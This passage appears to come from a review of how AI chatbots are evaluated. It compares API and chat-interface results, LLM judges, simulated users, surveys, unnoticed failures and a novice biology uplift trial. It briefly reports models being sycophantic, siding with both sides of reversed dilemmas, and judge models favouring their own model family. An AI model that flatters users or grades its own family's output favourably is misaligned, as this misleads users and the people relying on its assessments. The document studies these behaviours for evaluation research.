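The sycophancy test uses pairs of posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The second post in each pair reverses who is in the wrong, so a model that sides with the writer both times is flattering at least one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both writers in 27% of pairs through the API and in 56% through the chat interface. A researcher who tested it only through the API would have underestimated by about half how often it does this in the chat interface.

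The systems' rankings also differed between the two routes, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored about 92% to 96%, but 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. A benchmark can therefore separate strong systems from weak ones, but a system that leads by a point or two may not keep that lead in the chat window.

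Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the interface's scores by changing the API's settings or by adding publicly circulating versions of the hidden instructions. The companies don't disclose which model answers in the chat window, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. Ordinary users can also search the web, which may improve answers to factual questions. The 3.4-point gap is therefore better evidence that API scores don't transfer reliably to the chat interface than it is of how much worse users' answers are.

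### Language models as judges

Many evaluators now use a language model to grade replies, because human graders are slow and expensive. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges predict users' reactions. Most of the team work on Tencent's assistant Yuanbao, and the conversations came from a widely used Chinese AI assistant. The researchers selected 1,000 replies with signs of a satisfied user and 1,000 with signs of a dissatisfied one, and asked 26 models to tell them apart.

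Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall accuracy, 75.3%. It recognised 89.1% of the good replies but only 61.5% of the bad ones. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on bad replies, at 65.1%, while DeepSeek V3 recognised just 11.6%. All 26 models were better at recognising good replies than bad ones. The researchers suspect this is because users often disliked a reply for being long-winded or insensitive rather than wrong.

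Such a judge also makes chatbots look more alike than they are. Suppose one chatbot gives bad replies to 20 users in 100 and another to 40. A judge as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 21 of the first chatbot's replies and 31 of the second's, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to 10. This assumes the judge is equally accurate for both chatbots, which it may not be. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred replies from their own model families 75% to 84% of the time.

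*UXBench* also trained its own judge on about 17,000 examples of user feedback. This judge recognised 72.4% of the bad replies, more than any of the 26 ready-made models, and 82.1% of the good ones.

The researchers then used this judge to score new replies to conversations in which the original assistant had failed. Newer models tended to do better, but the correlation between release date and performance was only 0.52, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85. Claude Opus 4.7 gave good replies in 44.5% of these cases, compared with 49.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The link between capability and satisfaction may therefore be weak. But release date is a crude measure of capability, the conversations were mostly in Chinese, and the researchers compared the judge's assessments with human ones on only 30 queries.

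User feedback is hard to interpret. In 40,000 conversations, users clicked "dislike" only 65 times, so the researchers also counted behaviour such as repeating or rephrasing a question. But someone may rephrase a question because the answer was poor, or because it gave them a better idea of what to ask.

Public votes are more plentiful, but they measure popularity rather than benefit. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written answers with 1.17 million answers from question-and-answer sites. Models told to write something more engaging added more explicit reasoning, but readers voted more for emotional and memorable answers.

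### Simulated users

Evaluators can test a whole conversation by having a language model play the user, but these simulated users are unusually easy to deal with. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes their messages as predictable, cooperative and well structured. This may be one reason simulated patients did so much better than real people in the UK medical trial.

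Simulations can also make a system look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using agents that handle customer requests for a shop. The simulation underestimated how well the agents did on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Because the errors run in both directions, a developer can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The simulation was also worst at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so testing with simulated customers could hide the problems those speakers have.

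Giving simulated users more detailed instructions can help. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing to compare ways of simulating users. Simulators that received a profile of the user's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a correlation of 0.7 on both tasks. That may be good enough for choosing which of several designs to test on people. But a simulator that predicts whether a pupil will like a tutor may not predict whether the pupil will pass an exam.

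### Satisfaction surveys

Surveying real users avoids the problems of simulation but can miss large differences between chatbots. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed people in late 2025, mostly through online technology forums and professional networks. Claude averaged 3.80 on a five-point scale, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78.

The three did not differ significantly, but only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, so the true difference between those two could be up to roughly 0.4 points in either direction. That is larger than the gap of about 0.3 points between the leaders and Gemini, which scored 3.51. Respondents also rated chatbots they had chosen to use, and people who disliked one had probably stopped using it.

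Ratings varied more with users' history than with the choice of chatbot. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had used another chatbot first rated it 2.82. So the same product can get very different ratings depending on what people compare it with or which kind of people try it first.

Questions about particular tasks were more informative. For technical work, users rated Claude 4.00 and Gemini 3.19, a statistically significant difference. A survey that asks only about overall satisfaction mixes people who want help with code and people who want help with emails, so it may not show which chatbot is better for either task.

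### Failures that users don't notice

Users can't report a failure they haven't noticed, but someone who reads the conversation later may spot it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to look for failures in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. When the researchers replaced the old replies with ones from three current models, they found far fewer failures, but most were still invisible.

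*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), by the same researchers, examines whether skilled users notice more. They sampled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. A language model rated how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot, for example by refining a request or questioning an answer. The main results leave out two large groups of unusual conversations, one of which appears to come from a single automated service. The last two rows of the table follow from the first three. The language models classed the remaining failed conversations as a mixture of visible and invisible failure.

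| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those with only invisible failure | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Share of those with only visible failure | 12% | 59% |
| Share of all conversations with only invisible failure | about 21% | about 14% |
| Share of all conversations with only visible failure | about 3% | about 38% |

Potts and Sudhof found that more fluent users succeeded more often, after allowing for task difficulty and conversation length. A larger share of beginners' conversations failed without any clear sign from the user, even though beginners brought easier tasks (an average difficulty of 1.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the most fluent users). A company that counted only complaints would miss these failures and conclude that its chatbot serves beginners very well and experts badly.

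Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because objecting to a bad answer both makes the failure visible and raises the user's fluency rating. The study therefore can't show that teaching beginners to object would improve their results, though it seems sensible to try. Language models did all the labelling, and if they overlook bad replies as often as the judges in the *UXBench* test did, they missed some failures, perhaps especially those where the user didn't object.

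WildChat also has no record of what people did after they closed the chat, so it can't show whether someone like the tenant got her deposit back.

### Measuring what changes for the user

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose building evaluation around such outcomes. They argue that current tests fail in three ways:

- *Proxy displacement* means treating a convenient measure as if it were the goal. In one of their cases, a health-care algorithm used cost as a stand-in for medical need.
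- *Temporal collapse* means mistaking performance during use for lasting ability, as anyone would who judged GPT Base by practice scores.
- *Distributional concealment* means letting an average hide the people a system fails. The same health-care algorithm enrolled too few Black patients.

Twenty-eight cases from education, medicine, software and law illustrate these failures. The cases show that the failures occur in several fields, but not how common they are, because the collection leaves out deployments that went well.

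One definition of utility is *U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before), where *C* is a list of measures of what a person can do, such as making good decisions or remembering what they have learned. "Before" can mean the person's ability before they first used the system, or their ability without it at the same point in time.

The measured benefit of an AI tutor depends on the baseline. Suppose a pupil's score rises from 40 to 55 over a term with the tutor, while the scores of similar pupils without it rise from 40 to 52. The pupil has improved by 15 points since the start of term, but only 3 of those points are uplift, the improvement caused by the tutor.

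The proposed evaluation has four stages:

1. List the people the system affects and what each group wants to achieve.
2. Decide which abilities matter for those goals and how to measure them.
3. Predict how using the system could change those abilities, for better or worse.
4. Measure the changes over time and report them separately for each group.

The last stage includes testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe an invented company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports that the assistant passes 89% of coding tests and that engineers finish their work 32% faster. The full evaluation gives a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors, whose own skills decline, and −0.5 for security review.

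To decide whether to buy the assistant, the company still has to weigh these groups against each other. If senior engineers get 60% of the weight, juniors 30% and security 10%, total utility is +0.10. If seniors get 30% and juniors 60%, it is −0.11, so the recommendation reverses even though the measurements are the same.

Mondal and Bhardwaj say that the weights should depend on the people and the context, and warn that any single total hides information. They want evaluators to publish their goals and measures before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Publishing them would expose a biased choice, but it wouldn't settle who gets to choose. A manager who buys the software may care most about this year's output, while a junior engineer may care more about still being employable in five years. Benchmarks have the same problem, since a vendor that reports only speed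 has in effect given every other outcome a weight of zero.

A more practical difficulty is that these studies are slow. The UK medical trial collected its data in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2026, after newer models had overtaken all three that it tested. A study of lasting skills would take even longer. Mondal and Bhardwaj want to speed up evaluation with simulated users and quick proxy measures, both checked against data from real deployments. In their invented example, a simulation takes nine days to predict a loss of skill that would otherwise take a year to observe.

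Nobody has shown that this works. A simulator calibrated on one model may fail on the next, especially if people use the new model differently. Mondal and Bhardwaj take this objection seriously and would not judge whether a system is useful by simulation alone. That leaves slow studies of real people as the final check, at least for uses where mistakes are serious. Some findings from these studies may still hold for newer models, though. Patients will probably go on leaving out important symptoms even with a better chatbot, so a developer can design for that without waiting for another trial.

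### When the task is dangerous

The gap also matters for estimates of how much harm AI could help people do. Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has led to fears that they could help untrained people produce viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience.

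Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

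Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These novices showed a smaller effect than a benchmark score alone would have suggested. But with only nine successes in total, the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled their chances of success. The result gives a company reason to hesitate before buying the models to train laboratory staff, though the uncertainty also gives governments reason to stay concerned about misuse.

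The average user's results are also less informative about danger than about benefit, because a single success could do great harm. People with more training than these participants might get results much closer to the best the models can support. For them, a test under favourable conditions may be the better guide, even though it exaggerates what most novices would achieve. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much newer ones would help.
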